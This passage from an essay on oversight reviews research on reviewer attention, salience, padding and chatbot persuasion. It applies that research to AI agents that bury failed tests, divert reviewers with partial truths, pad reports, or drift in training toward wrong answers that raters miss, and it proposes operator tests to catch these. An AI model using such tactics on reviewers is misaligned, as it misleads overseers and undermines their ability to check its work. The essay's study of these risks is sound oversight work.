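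Order also affects AI reviewers. *Tampered ML* (2026) asked AI models to choose between an original machine-learning experiment and a version with a flaw added to it. The models often chose the original in one order but not in the other. Even then, their explanations usually named the actual flaw (92% of the time for Anthropic's Opus 4.6), so the correct choices weren't just lucky guesses. An operator can at least run an AI reviewer again with the order reversed and look into any case where the verdict changes. A human reviewer can't repeat the review in the same way, because they have already read the report.

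### Diverting attention with a real answer

A sender can also steer a reviewer by choosing which of the reviewer's questions to answer. In Persson's model, a sender draws attention away from an inconvenient topic by raising another. Kirneva (2023), in *Informing to Divert Attention*, shows that giving some real information about the inconvenient topic can work better.

Suppose a reviewer has to judge the security and speed of a code change. The agent wants her to judge speed correctly, but it wants the same security verdict whatever the truth, so it prefers to leave her uncertain about security. Her uncertainty on each topic is measured by the variance, the average squared error of her best guess, which starts at 4 for security and 3 for speed. Her total loss is the uncertainty left on both topics plus the effort of checking.

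The agent can report on one topic, and she can then check one topic herself at a cost of $\lambda$ per nat. If she checks a topic with variance $v_0$, she chooses the remaining variance $v$ to minimise

$$v + \frac{\lambda}{2}\ln\frac{v_0}{v},$$

which gives $v = \lambda/2$. She gains most by checking the topic that she is less certain about. Without a report, she would check security.

The agent can keep her from checking security by telling her just enough about it to reduce its variance from 4 to 3. Speed is now at least as uncertain, so she checks speed instead (ties go in the agent's favor). She learns something true about security but ends up knowing less about it than if the agent had said nothing.

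Assume that the agent gains as much from each unit of uncertainty left on security as it loses from each unit left on speed. Kirneva's formulas then give these results:

| What the reviewer does | What the agent reports | Variance left, security | Variance left, speed | Her loss, with effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks the less certain topic, cost 2 | Part of the truth on security | 3 | 1 | 5.1 |
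| Checks the less certain topic, cost 4 | Everything on speed | 2 | 0 | 3.4 |
| Checks nothing | Everything on speed | 4 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Always checks security, cost 2 | Everything on speed | 1 | 0 | 2.4 |

The reviewer does worse when checking is easy than when it is hard. At a difficulty of 4, she would leave much uncertainty about security anyway, so the agent has no need to divert her and explains speed in full. At a difficulty of 2, she would check security thoroughly, so the agent would rather she spend her attention on speed. Kirneva points out in a later abstract that the reviewer would be better off if she could commit to doing no research of her own or to using worse information.

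She would do better still with a rule that she always checks security, whatever the report says. The agent would then gain nothing by diverting her. But to set such a rule, she has to know in advance where her interests conflict with the agent's. A fixed checklist could cover familiar risks such as passwords and file access, but not a conflict that nobody has thought of.

### Features that stand out

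Kirneva's reviewer directs her attention sensibly, given what she knows. Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2022), in *Salience*, start from psychological research showing that attention is partly involuntary. Some things draw attention, whether or not they matter for the decision, because they contrast with their surroundings, are surprising compared with what a person remembers, or are prominent, like a headline.

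In their theory, an option with features $a_1, a_2, \ldots$ should be worth $\sum_k \pi_k a_k$ to a person, where $\pi_k$ is how much feature $k$ really matters to her. She acts instead on

$$\hat{V} = \sum_k w_k \pi_k a_k,$$

where $w_k$ is larger for features that stand out. One measure of how much a feature stands out is its proportional distance from a reference value $\bar a$, such as the average of the options or what she remembers as normal:

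$$\sigma(a, \bar a) = \frac{|a - \bar a|}{|a + \bar a|}.$$

Suppose an agent's change fails 12 tests. If the report compares this with the 10 that failed last week, the measure is 2/22, or 0.09. If it compares this with a target of 2, the measure is 10/14, or 0.71. The number of failures is the same in each case, and both comparisons may be true.

A rationally inattentive reader might overlook the failures too, but she would read more carefully if the stakes rose. In the salience account, prominent details can draw her attention away from her goals, even in important decisions. Layout can then change her decision without changing the information or the effort it takes to read. Bordalo and colleagues describe an experiment that varied how long people saw the possible losses and gains of a gamble. People who saw the losses for longer became more reluctant to risk them.

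The two theories also disagree about whether true information can hurt. A rationally inattentive reader can ignore a fact she doesn't need, so adding one does her no harm unless the sender changes something else in response. In the salience account, adding a true fact can harm her. Bordalo and colleagues give the example of a salesman who truthfully tells a customer that her new phone could break and then sells her overpriced insurance. Experience helps people ignore distractions. A practised driver isn't distracted by every person on the pavement, and an experienced code reviewer may likewise pay little attention to an agent's bold type.

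Salience also limits what padding can do. In one classic experiment, people had to find a red letter T. They found it quickly among any number of blue Ls, but had to search one letter at a time when it was among blue Ts and red Ls, because no single feature set it apart. Persson's flood of irrelevant topics works only when no single feature sets the important topic apart. A single red security warning would stand out among a hundred plain headings, so a sender who wants to hide it has to make it look like the others, either by printing it plainly or by printing forty warnings in red.

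### When is an order manipulative?

Every document has some order, so a rule against influencing reviewers through order would prohibit every document. Alphabetical order isn't neutral either, because it still leads reviewers to give some files less attention than others.

One way to judge whether an ordering is manipulative is to ask why the sender chose it. An agent that puts a failed test last so that the reviewer will miss it is manipulating her, while one that lists tests in the order they ran is not. Senders also sometimes present information when their audience is attentive so that it will be understood. *Timing complex news to target attention* finds evidence that companies file complex news when investors are paying more attention.

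It is hard to tell whether an AI system put bad news last to hide it or out of a habit from training. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (Frey and Ethayarajh, 2026) faces the same difficulty with online sellers whose product descriptions steer AI shopping agents. It defines this steering by its outcome, because a seller may do it deliberately, by copying successful rivals or by accident. Intent still affects how an overseer should respond, because an agent that buried a finding on purpose has probably hidden other things, while one that did so out of habit only needs to change its layout.

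A test based on effect measures whether the order led to a worse decision. An operator can run it by giving the same report to different reviewers in different orders, but it is hard to decide which alternative to compare an order with. In the report with twenty findings, the reviewer reaches a flaw in tenth place 39% of the time, which is less often than if the order were random but much more often than if the flaw came last. The same problem arises with Kirneva's agent. Its partial report on security leaves the reviewer slightly better off than no report (a loss of 5.1 instead of 5.4) but much worse off than a full report on speed followed by her own check of security (2.4).

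The effect also depends on the reader, so the same headline can help one reviewer and mislead another. In *The Attention–Information Tradeoff*, Serra-Garcia (2025) gave freelance writers incentives to attract attention to scientific findings. Their texts contained less information but no more errors. Interested readers, who went on to find out more, ended up knowing more than they otherwise would have, but the majority didn't look further and ended up knowing less.

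A third possibility is to ask what order the reviewer would have chosen if she had known the contents. This lets a sender put the worst defect first, because she would want that even though it influences her. It also accounts for her limited time, since she would choose an order that works even if she stops halfway. Reviewers do have preferences about order. Rahman and colleagues report an earlier survey of 1,355 developers in which only 10% considered alphabetical order the best, and many preferred to see related files together.

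Developers' preferences about file order may rest on a mistake, however. Most participants in Fregnan and colleagues' experiment didn't believe that position had affected them, and a developer who thinks position doesn't affect her has little reason to insist on seeing the riskiest file first. The test should therefore be what she would choose if she also knew how position affects her. An order can fail this test without being manipulative. Few developers would choose alphabetical order, for example, but the tool applies it to everyone's files alike.

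An order is manipulative when it departs from what an informed reviewer would choose in a way that favours the sender. An operator can look for this without knowing anyone's intent by comparing where an agent puts good news and equally important bad news. If placement did not depend on whether the news was good or bad, serious defects in reports with twenty findings would appear at position 10.5 on average. Over 100 such reports with one serious defect each, chance would rarely move this average by more than about 1.2 places. An average of 15 would need an explanation, and "the tests ran last" would be a good explanation only if successful tests appeared equally late.

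This comparison requires someone to know independently what the defects are, for instance by planting them. It also can't settle a dispute about a single report, because a random order would put the flaw last one time in twenty.

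## Cognitive load, distraction and acceptance by rule of thumb

A reviewer can approve a forty-page report after reading almost none of it, because she assumes that anyone who wrote so much must have done the work. This is heuristic acceptance, which means agreeing because of a surface cue, such as length, without weighing the content. Psychologists have studied it since the 1970s, mostly with students who read or heard arguments about campus issues.

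### Two routes to persuasion

The best-known account comes from the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo, who set it out in full in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (1986). "Elaboration" means thinking carefully about the arguments in a message. People who do this take the central route, and the message persuades them only if they find the arguments good. Others take the peripheral route and rely on cues, such as the speaker's expertise or the number of arguments. Most cases fall between these extremes.

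The central route requires both motivation and ability. People are more motivated when the topic affects them or when they are responsible for the decision. Distraction, a lack of background knowledge or a hard-to-follow message reduces their ability. So a reviewer who badly wants to get a decision right may still rely on cues because the material is too hard. Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) found that argument quality mainly influenced students personally affected by the topic, while the speaker's expertise mainly influenced the others.

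Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, drew a similar distinction between systematic readers, who evaluate the arguments, and heuristic readers, who apply rules learned from experience, such as "experts are usually right". This distinction became the heuristic-systematic model. Applying a rule saves effort but leads to more mistakes, so Chaiken expects people to read carefully when being right matters more to them than saving effort.

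Matějka and McKay's rationally inattentive reader makes the same trade-off, and she too reads more when the stakes rise. When she doesn't take in the content, she chooses the option that is usually best and allows for the mistakes this will cause. The heuristic reader instead relies on whatever cue is in front of her, which the sender often controls.

### Distraction and load

In a 1976 experiment, Petty, Gary Wells and Timothy Brock had students listen to a message about tuition fees while keeping track of flashes on a screen. Distraction made weak arguments more persuasive and strong arguments less so. The usual explanation is that distraction makes it harder for listeners to think of objections to weak arguments and further support for strong ones.

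Interrupting the reviewer therefore helps a sender with a weak case and hurts one with a strong case. An AI agent that sends a maintainer many small questions while she reviews its code distracts her in this way, even if every question is reasonable.

Daniel Gilbert and colleagues went further in the early 1990s, arguing that people automatically believe a statement when they understand it and need further effort to reject it. They showed people statements about the meanings of unfamiliar words, told them whether each was true or false, and sometimes interrupted them with another task. The interruptions led people to remember false statements as true, but not true ones as false. If this holds for reviewers, a reviewer under pressure who reads "the input is always valid" and then a warning that this is wrong might remember the claim but forget the warning.

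Researchers have since disputed how general the effect is. Hasson, Simmons and Todorov reported in 2005 that it disappeared for statements that would be informative if false. *A Spinozan Model of Persuasion* (Carpenter, 2010) tested a theory of persuasion that, like Gilbert's view, is named after Spinoza. In an experiment with 360 people, those who formed their opinion afterwards from memory agreed with the message more than those who judged it as they read, as the theory predicts. But the strength of the arguments still influenced those who relied on memory, contrary to the theory.

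### Counting arguments instead of weighing them

In a 1984 study by Petty and Cacioppo, students read either three or nine arguments, strong or weak, for a new policy at their university. Students with little personal stake in the policy agreed with it more after reading nine arguments than after three, even when the arguments were weak. Students who would be affected by the policy responded to the quality of the arguments, so additional weak ones didn't persuade them.

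Chaiken's experiment seems to contradict this. The 183 students in the analysis read two or six arguments from an administrator who had just praised or insulted students. Those who expected to discuss the topic later were more persuaded by six arguments than by two, and the administrator's likeability made no difference to them. The other students were influenced by likeability but not by the number of arguments.

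The results are compatible if the number of arguments can persuade careful and careless readers for different reasons. Six good reasons should persuade a careful reader more than two, while a careless reader may simply count them. Chaiken's careless readers had no need to count, because the administrator's manner gave them an easier cue. The elaboration likelihood model allows for this, since under it the same feature can serve as an argument, serve as a cue or change how much people think. That flexibility also makes the model hard to refute, and an operator can't predict from it which cue a hurried reviewer will use.

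Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985), in *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion*, separated length from the number of arguments. They first asked 120 students to list facts about environmental protection and things they had done for it. One or two weeks later, the students read three arguments against protection. The long version of each argument had about 160 words and the short version about half as many, with essentially the same information. These are the average opinions afterwards on a 15-point scale, where a higher number means that the message was more persuasive (the average before reading was 2.2):

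| Facts and actions listed | Long version | Short version | Strong arguments | Weak arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 4 | 5.4 | 3.9 | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| 4 to 6 | 4.1 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 3.5 |
| More than 6 | 3.5 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 2.8 |

Length moved the students who knew least by 1.5 points and hardly affected the others. Wood and colleagues suggest that people learn the rule that length implies strength because, in their experience, strong cases tend to come with long, detailed arguments. But the experiment was small, and the difference between the groups' responses to length could be due to chance.

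### Which results have held up

Large replications have tested only part of this research. FORRT's *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion*, an entry in a database of replications, summarises one with 2,365 people. Strong arguments persuaded them more than weak ones, but the effect was small, explaining about 3% of the variation. The replication didn't reproduce the original experiment's finding that argument strength matters more to people who enjoy thinking. Luttrell, Petty and Xu then reproduced it with a revised procedure, according to *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat* (2017). Petty co-wrote the original study, so a replication by an independent team would be more convincing. Neither study tested distraction or the number of arguments.

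Kerr, Schultz and colleagues used a replication analysis to question whether the elaboration likelihood model is still relevant to advertising (*Does Traditional Advertising Theory Apply to the Digital World?*).

As *A Normative And Empirical Approach* (2002) points out, Petty and Cacioppo call a message strong if it produces mostly favourable thoughts in people told to think about it. This makes it almost true by definition that people who think carefully prefer strong arguments. Experiments that use this definition therefore don't show that careful readers recognise sound arguments, and an attentive reviewer could still accept a bad argument that sounds good.

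Kruglanski and Thompson (1999), in *Persuasion by a Single Route*, reject the division into two routes. They treat cues and arguments as two forms of evidence, which people use in the same way to reach a conclusion. On this view, a reviewer who trusts a report because it is long is treating length as evidence. She isn't necessarily careless, though she may give length more weight than it deserves.

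### What padding should do to a calibrated reader

A reader is calibrated if her confidence matches how often she is right. If a sender pads good and bad work equally, as in Persson's model, the padding shouldn't change her confidence. But a reader who takes length as a sign of strength will become more confident.

This prediction can be tested even if the longer text contains some useful information. A calibrated reader's beliefs must average to her starting belief, as the judge's did in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example. Useful text raises her confidence in good items and lowers it in bad ones, and these changes cancel out across all items. So if an experimenter randomly chooses which items get a longer explanation, her average confidence should be the same for both lengths. The longer text can help her only by making her better at telling good items from bad ones.

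A reader who fails this test may still be following a rule that used to work. The reviewer who gains 1 from a good item and loses 4 from a bad one accepts when she is at least 80% confident that the item is good. Suppose that 75% of items are good, and that in her experience 60% of good items and 30% of bad ones come with a long report. A long report then raises her confidence to 86%, and a short one lowers it to 63%. If she accepts only items with long reports, she accepts 450 good and 75 bad items per thousand, for a net gain of 150, which is better than rejecting everything.

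Now suppose an AI system writes a long report for every item. If she keeps her rule, she accepts all 1,000 items, including 250 bad ones, and loses 250. Her rule may have worked before only because people had to put effort into writing long reports.

### Padded reviews and longer explanations

Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) tested padding most directly, in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*. They made longer versions of ten reviews of machine-learning papers without adding new content, for instance by repeating the summary and copying in the paper's abstract. The average length rose from 268 to 755 words. Each of 458 people who had reviewed other papers for the same conference rated one version of one review, with access to the paper.

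The padded versions scored 0.56 points higher on a seven-point scale. Ratings of how well the review covered the required aspects rose by 0.83 on a five-point scale, although the padding covered nothing new. This is the opposite of what the argument for treating a flood of information as bad news predicts. It also suggests that expertise protects people less than Wood and colleagues' results imply. But the evaluators had little at stake, and they were rating the quality of a review, not deciding whether to believe it.

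*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of length in AI output. In it, 179 people estimated the probability that an AI system's answers to exam and trivia questions were correct. Some answers came with a long explanation, others with a short one or with only a statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]". For one of the three AI models, the median lengths were 115, 34 and 9 words.

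People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, they would rate the right answer higher about 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with the bare statement, compared with 50% by guessing. The models' internal probabilities would be higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time, so they contained useful information that the explanations didn't convey.

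This is close to the pattern that separates the two readers, because length changed average confidence even though it varied independently of whether the answer was right. But the longer texts also added some content. One opened with doubts about its answer and ended with an argument that it was correct, so its content may have raised confidence as well as its length. Most participants also knew little about the exam subjects, unlike a maintainer who reviews code in her own project.

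Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, followed confidence and accuracy step by step. In their first experiment, 27 people solved visual puzzles, then saw an AI system's answer, and finally saw an explanation:

| Stage | Correct answers | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
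| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The explanation made participants more confident without improving their accuracy. But they weren't simply overconfident at every step, because the AI's answer had improved their accuracy without raising their confidence. The explanation always came last, so confidence could have risen just because participants looked at the puzzle again.

Explanations did help in another of their experiments, in which 80 people answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. Accuracy was 72.5% when people saw the AI's answer with its explanation and 48.5% when they saw only the answer. They corrected 47.5% of the AI's mistakes with explanations, still less than half, and 27.5% without. One likely reason explanations helped here is that readers can check a verbal argument line by line against the question, while a description of a visual pattern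 is harder to check.

Explanations can also make people follow an AI system more often without making their decisions more accurate. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), much of the increase in following the AI came from cases where it was wrong. People spent the most time on the most persuasive explanations, so an employer can't assume that people who review slowly are reviewing critically.

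Other experiments vary the detail in answers without isolating length. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) found in a study of 304 people that detailed answers in a moderately confident tone changed beliefs most. The detailed answers contained more facts, statistics and sources, which could reasonably persuade a calibrated reader. *Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026) found that many people trusted the worse of two AI answers more when it was clearer, more detailed or easier to act on, but these qualities are hard to separate.

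### When explanations make no difference

Some studies found that explanations had no effect on acceptance or confidence. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, had 16 hospital staff decide on suggested changes to a shift plan while wearing eye-tracking glasses. With explanations, they accepted an average of 4.50 of six suggestions, compared with 4.44 without. Their confidence averaged 5.75 out of 7 with explanations and 5.69 without.

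The explanations did change where people looked. The median share of viewing time spent on the advice rose from 18.8% to 23.7%, while the share spent on the shift plan fell from 71.2% to 63.5%. A planner would use the shift plan to check the advice, and Rollwagen and colleagues suggest that the explanations reduced the need for checking. Checking less could be a problem if an explanation were wrong, but the study didn't measure whether people accepted bad advice more often.

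With only 16 participants, the study can't rule out a sizeable effect on acceptance. If each person's two scores were moderately correlated (0.5), the results would be consistent with an increase of nearly one suggestion in six. The explanations were only a few words long, such as "reduction of overstaffing", so we can learn little from the study about the effect of long texts. However, the participants were experienced staff doing a realistic task, so the results are more relevant to professional reviewers than results from studies using trivia questions.

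The fact-checking experiment in *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is harder to dismiss because it had about 200 participants in three groups. When the AI's advice was wrong, average confidence on a seven-point scale was similar across the groups, at 5.76 without explanations and 5.59 and 5.70 with two kinds of explanation. Trust didn't differ between the groups either. The explanations may have had little influence because participants could inspect the underlying evidence.

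The experiments suggest that readers don't always discount padding correctly, but they don't show that every explanation increases confidence. Length seems most likely to mislead reviewers who can't easily check the content, although the experts in Goldberg and colleagues' study could consult the papers and still preferred the padded reviews.

An operator could test its own reviewers by padding a random half of its AI system's reports with repetition and comparing acceptance rates. It would need about 200 reports in each group to reliably detect a rise from 80% to 90%. If reviewers accepted more of the padded reports, the operator could tell them which acceptances were mistakes and repeat the test to see whether they were following an outdated rule that they could unlearn.

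## Fact-dense persuasion by chatbots

A chatbot can lengthen a report by adding dozens of facts within seconds, rather than by repeating itself. In large experiments on political opinions, chatbots that made more factual claims usually changed people's minds more. It is less clear whether the facts informed people or overwhelmed them.

### Counting claims

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults talk with one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers told the models to persuade and randomly assigned each conversation one of eight strategies, such as telling stories or presenting facts and evidence.

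Using facts and evidence was the most persuasive strategy. It moved opinions by 10.6 points relative to a control group, compared with 8.3 points when the model was told only to be as persuasive as possible.

The researchers also measured claim density, defined as the number of checkable factual claims in a whole conversation. GPT-4o extracted 466,769 such claims from about 91,000 conversations. Two professional fact-checkers counted the claims in 198 messages, and their counts correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.87.

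Strategies that produced more claims were also more persuasive. Each additional claim was associated with 0.3 more points of opinion change. The average correlation was 0.76, but its interval is wide (0.05 to 0.99) because there were so few strategies to compare. Across all the models, training methods and strategies, claim density accounted for 44% of the explainable variation in persuasion. However, the researchers randomised the strategies rather than the number of claims, so other differences between strategies, such as telling stories instead of citing statistics, could also have affected persuasion.

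The advantage of facts also depends on the model. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, gave newer models the same instruction to use facts and evidence. In their first experiment, the instruction made no overall difference. It made Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 slightly more persuasive, but OpenAI's GPT-4.1 less so: GPT-4.1 raised the share of people taking its side by 12.7 percentage points with the instruction and 17.1 without it.

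### What happened to accuracy

In the 2025 experiments, a second AI model checked each claim against the web and rated 81% of them accurate. Accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other strategies.

The most persuasive conversations contained 22.1 claims on average, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. The average conversation contained 5.6 claims, of which 16% were inaccurate. The most persuasive conversations also contained about three times as many accurate claims, so these figures don't show that inaccurate claims made them more persuasive.

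Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that the inaccuracy was a by-product. Telling one model to make up information did not make it more persuasive, but this is a weak test because the instruction raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

### AI against champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours each and could win up to £1,000. The people being persuaded weren't told whether their partner was human.

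AI moved opinions 6.0 points further than the debaters did. Forty-three debaters then returned for about eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. After the coaching, AI still moved opinions 4.1 points further than they did.

The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about 95 seconds. The researchers therefore added a capped AI, which wrote about 55 words per reply and took 92 seconds to send each one. Its lead over the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

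The cap reduced the AI's claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. It also lowered people's ratings of argument strength and of how much they learned by about 12 points each, roughly twice the drop in their ratings of how understood they felt and how much they enjoyed the conversation. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the logarithm of the number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasion.

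### What the cap can and cannot show

The capped AI shows that the advantage depended on writing more, writing faster or both. To tell which, the experiment would also have needed an AI that wrote long replies slowly and one that wrote short replies quickly.

Speed alone seems unlikely to have overwhelmed anyone. The AI sent its next message only after the person had answered the last one. A reply of 294 words takes a little over a minute to read, and people had up to four minutes before the conversation ended for inactivity. The slow replies also gave people time to think of objections or lose interest.

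The coached debaters look like evidence against claim density, because they made 54% more claims without a significant gain in persuasion. But 54% amounted to only 1.6 claims, which implies a rise from about 3 to 4.6. How much should that have helped? If the whole effect of the cap came from the lost claims, each doubling of the number of claims is worth about 2.6 points, since

$$\frac{4.2}{\log_2(37/12)} \approx 2.6,$$

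where 4.2 is the AI's lead over its capped version. This rate gives a rough prediction for the other comparisons:

| Comparison | Claims per conversation | Lead predicted from claims | Lead observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI over capped AI | 37 and 12 | 4.2 (sets the rate) | 4.2 |
| Coached over uncoached debaters | 4.6 and 3 | 1.6 | 1.0 (−0.5 to 2.5) |
| Capped AI over coached debaters | 12 and 4.6 | 3.6 | 0.0 (−1.7 to 1.6) |

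The coaching result roughly matches the gain predicted from claim density, but the experiment was too small to distinguish a gain of that size from no gain. The last row is harder to explain, because the capped AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters and persuaded no better. Either the debaters chose or used their facts better, or the cap removed something besides claims, such as room to explain why a fact matters. If the cap did remove something else, the lost claims account for only part of the 4.2 points.

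### Informing, counting and overwhelming

Adding claims could make a message more persuasive in at least three ways. The claims could inform people, either because each fact adds something or because a longer list is more likely to include a fact that matters to a particular reader. People could take a large number of claims as a sign of a strong case, as Petty and Cacioppo's uninvolved students did. Or the claims could overwhelm people, who then give in because they can't check them or think of replies. Hackenburg and colleagues say that their data can't distinguish the first two explanations, and they mention the third as a possibility.

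The explanations predict different results if an experimenter changes one feature at a time:

| Change | If claims inform | If people count claims | If claims overwhelm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same claims in half the words | Little change | Little change | Less persuasion |
| Weak but true claims added | Little change | More persuasion | More persuasion |
| More time to read and reply | Little change, or more persuasion | Little change | Less persuasion |
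| Arguing for a wrong answer instead of a right one | Much less persuasion | Little change | Little change |

The last test matters most for oversight, but it requires questions with known answers, which most policy disputes don't have. It can also fail, because a sender can support a wrong answer with carefully selected true facts.

*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) is the closest existing test of the first row. It had chatbots argue against conspiracy theories that people believed. The standard chatbot lowered belief by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale. One told to keep its replies short lowered belief by 13.8 points, using about half as many words (588 per conversation instead of 1,226) and a third fewer claims (17.7 instead of 26.2). It mostly cut attempts to build rapport and kept the evidence. Given the interval for the difference, brevity is unlikely to have weakened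 the effect by more than about 1.5 points. A chatbot told to persuade without facts or reasoning lowered belief by only 3.8 points.

This suggests that information matters more than length, at least at these lengths. It is weaker evidence on whether people are swayed by the number of claims, because 17.7 claims is still a lot, and losing a third of the claims is a much smaller cut than the two thirds that the capped AI lost. The chatbot was also arguing against theories that are mostly false. Hackenburg and colleagues cite other experiments in which AI persuaded people to adopt conspiracy beliefs, so success in debunking them doesn't show that people follow the evidence in general.

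Other results from the debating experiments fit the idea that claims inform people less well. People barely noticed inaccuracy, as the share of a persuader's claims that were false correlated at only 0.05 with the feeling that the persuader had lied or made things up. False claims were also as strongly associated as true ones with feeling that one had learned a lot. People who can't tell true claims from false ones may still be weighing each claim as evidence, but what they report having learned is a poor measure of what they now know.

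How long the effects lasted doesn't settle the matter either. If the AI persuaded people by overwhelming them, its effect should fade faster than a human persuader's, because opinions formed without much thought tend to fade faster. After five to ten months, the AI's effect had instead faded proportionally less, from 12.9 to 1.9 points, compared with 7.3 to 0.4 for the human persuaders. But the remaining human effect is too small to measure precisely.

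### Telling people what the chatbot is trying to do

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, kept the chatbot the same and varied what people were told about it. They had 1,500 UK adults talk with a chatbot that used the 2025 instruction to persuade with facts, on 60 issues where persuasion had previously worked well. One group got no warning, another saw a label saying the content was AI-generated, and a third saw the label and also read that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion without telling them.

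| What people saw | Opinion change (points) | Claims per message |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 12.6 | 2.00 |
| AI label | 13.1 | 1.98 |
| AI label, aim and instructions | 6.3 | 2.04 |

The chatbot averaged 2.01 claims per message, almost three times as many as in the 2025 experiments, and 95.7% of them were accurate. A chatbot can therefore make many claims and still be mostly accurate. The AI label probably made no difference because 98% of people without it also knew they were talking to an AI.

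Warning people about the chatbot's aim halved its effect, although the number of claims stayed the same and the messages were no shorter or slower. Warned people reported arguing back more in their heads, and 15.5% of them openly disagreed in the chat, compared with 7.1% of those who weren't warned. Evidently, the unwarned people could have resisted more than they did. This counts against the idea that the volume of claims left them unable to argue back, but they may have seen no reason to try.

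This result is also compatible with people being persuaded by the information itself. A sensible reader should give less weight to facts once she learns that someone picked them to persuade her, as Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge does with the prosecutor's evidence. The warning also revealed that the chatbot had instructions to hide its aim, so the experiment can't separate the effect of learning about those instructions from the effect of learning about the aim.

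Other studies found that chatbots persuaded people even when they knew the chatbot's aim. Costello and colleagues told one group that the AI would try to change their minds, and belief in the conspiracy theory still fell by 9.1 points. Nature Asia notes that participants in Lin and colleagues' election experiments, published in 2025, also knew that the AI would try to persuade them. According to PsyPost, the chatbots in that research lost more than half of their persuasive power when they couldn't use facts. Telling people the aim may reduce persuasion less than showing them the chatbot's instructions, especially an instruction to conceal.

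### From political opinions to reviewing work

An AI system that submits work can produce claims as easily as a chatbot arguing about taxes, and checking them takes time. At two minutes per claim, a reviewer would need 74 minutes to check 37 claims and 24 minutes to check 12. But some of these claims are much easier to settle than political ones. If a coding agent reports that all tests pass, the reviewer can run the tests, so a false claim is riskier for the agent than it was for the chatbots.

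Expertise may protect people less than one would hope. In the debating experiments, AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. But the participants were members of the public, and even the better informed probably knew less about the issue than a maintainer knows about her own project. They also faced no consequences for being wrong.

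Reviewers often read a finished report instead of chatting with the agent that wrote it. In the 2025 experiments, conversations with two of the models were 41% and 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. A single tailored message against a conspiracy theory had about 79% of the effect of a conversation. A report is therefore likely to be somewhat less persuasive than a chat, unless the reviewer can question the agent.

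A change of opinion is also different from a decision. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked people to sign real petitions after talking with an AI. Of eight strategies, presenting facts about the issue was among the best at changing opinions and the worst at getting signatures, although it still raised signing by 16.2 percentage points. Getting signatures mostly meant persuading people to act on a view they already held. A reviewer has to decide either way, so her beliefs about the work probably affect her decision more than people's opinions on an issue affect whether they sign a petition.

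The length of an argument may sway a reviewer that is an AI model. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) found that AI models usually persuaded other models more with longer arguments, especially on questions with a right answer, though the benefit shrank when the arguments became very long.

The chatbots in the political experiments had instructions to persuade. A coding agent usually has no such instruction for its operator to show the reviewer. The operator could still tell the reviewer what the agent's training rewarded, but these experiments did not test whether that would make a reader more careful.

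Review work allows the test that political questions do not. An operator could take changes it knows are sound or defective, have an agent argue for accepting each one, using either 12 or 37 claims, and compare the reviewers' decisions. If the extra claims inform reviewers, the reviewers should accept more of the sound changes but not more of the defective ones.

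## How training can reward output that is hard to check

A coding agent can learn to produce work that reviewers wrongly approve, even if nobody told it to persuade them. If raters approve any output they can't find fault with, training on their approval favours output whose faults are hard to find.

### Two equally wrong answers

Suppose a system can give either a plain or a convoluted answer to a question, and both are wrong. Raters catch the mistake 60% of the time in the plain answer and 30% of the time in the convoluted one. An approved answer earns a reward of 1 and a rejected one earns 0. The plain answer therefore earns 0.4 on average and the convoluted one earns 0.7.

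Training makes answers that earn more reward more frequent. In a simple version, each round multiplies an answer's frequency by its average reward, then rescales the frequencies so they add up to 1. If the system starts by giving each answer half the time, it gives the convoluted one 64% of the time after one round and 94% after five. This shift can happen without anyone, including the system, intending it. After five rounds, raters catch 32% of the system's mistakes, down from 45%, although it makes as many as before.

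Training on approval also favours being right, as long as raters approve right answers. But compare the convoluted answer, which is always wrong, with a method that is right half the time and whose mistakes raters catch 60% of the time. If raters approve every right answer, that method earns

$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.7,$$

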